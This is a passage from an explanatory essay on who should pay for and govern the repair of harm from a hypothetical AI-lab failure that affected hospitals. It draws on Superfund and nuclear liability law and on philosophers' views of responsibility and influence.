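If they couldn't cover it either, the state would pay the rest. The philosopher Simon Caney has defended a related mixture for climate change, in which polluters pay first and the wealthy cover what remains, especially those whose wealth has an unjust history.

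American law on toxic waste works somewhat like this. Under the Superfund law of 1980, companies responsible for a polluted site must pay to clean it up. If the government can't find them or they have no money, a trust fund can pay, which Congress at first financed mainly through taxes on the oil and chemical industries. Those taxes lapsed at the end of 1995, and ordinary taxpayers paid more of the cost until Congress brought the taxes back in 2021 and 2022. If the labs lobbied well, taxpayers could also end up paying more of the cost of an AI fund that had the state as its last resort.

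A table like this also doesn't show who ends up paying. If Lab A raises its prices to cover its 34 units, the designer pays part of that bill. Regulators can't fully prevent this, but competition limits it because Lab C owes much less and can undercut Lab A.

### Who controls the money

Persson and Hedlund argue that a responsibility must come with enough influence to carry it out. Their example is an association that makes its board responsible for the finances but forbids it to make financial decisions. They also warn that giving the most responsibility to the most able makes people who are already powerful more powerful.

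Their warning applies to the fund. Under the mixed rule, the labs and investors pay 80 of the 100 units, so if votes were proportional to payments, they would control the inspection of their own networks. A payer needs only as much influence as its duty requires. Lab A needs to know what the inspectors want and to have a way to appeal mistakes, but it doesn't need a vote on whom they inspect. Hospitals and patients should have seats on the board even though they pay nothing, because they are the most vulnerable and know things the labs don't, such as how long a ward can manage without its drug records.

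### Repairing the damage

Whoever did the damage has the first duty to repair it. Lab A owes the hospital group its $60 million and owes the families compensation. The hospitals shouldn't have to wait years for a court to decide, so the state could pay them at once and recover the money from Lab A.

If Lab A went bankrupt, the state could turn to the rest of the industry for payment. Under American nuclear law, when the damage from a reactor accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the operators of other large reactors must contribute up to a fixed limit, even if they did nothing wrong. Their payments are more like insurance premiums than fines. If AI labs had to do the same, Lab C would have had a financial as well as a moral reason to call Lab B about its open connection.

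Only Lab A can carry out some of its duties, however much others pay. It has to tell the families what happened and who decided to skip the check, and give the other labs enough detail to look for the same fault in their own networks that afternoon.
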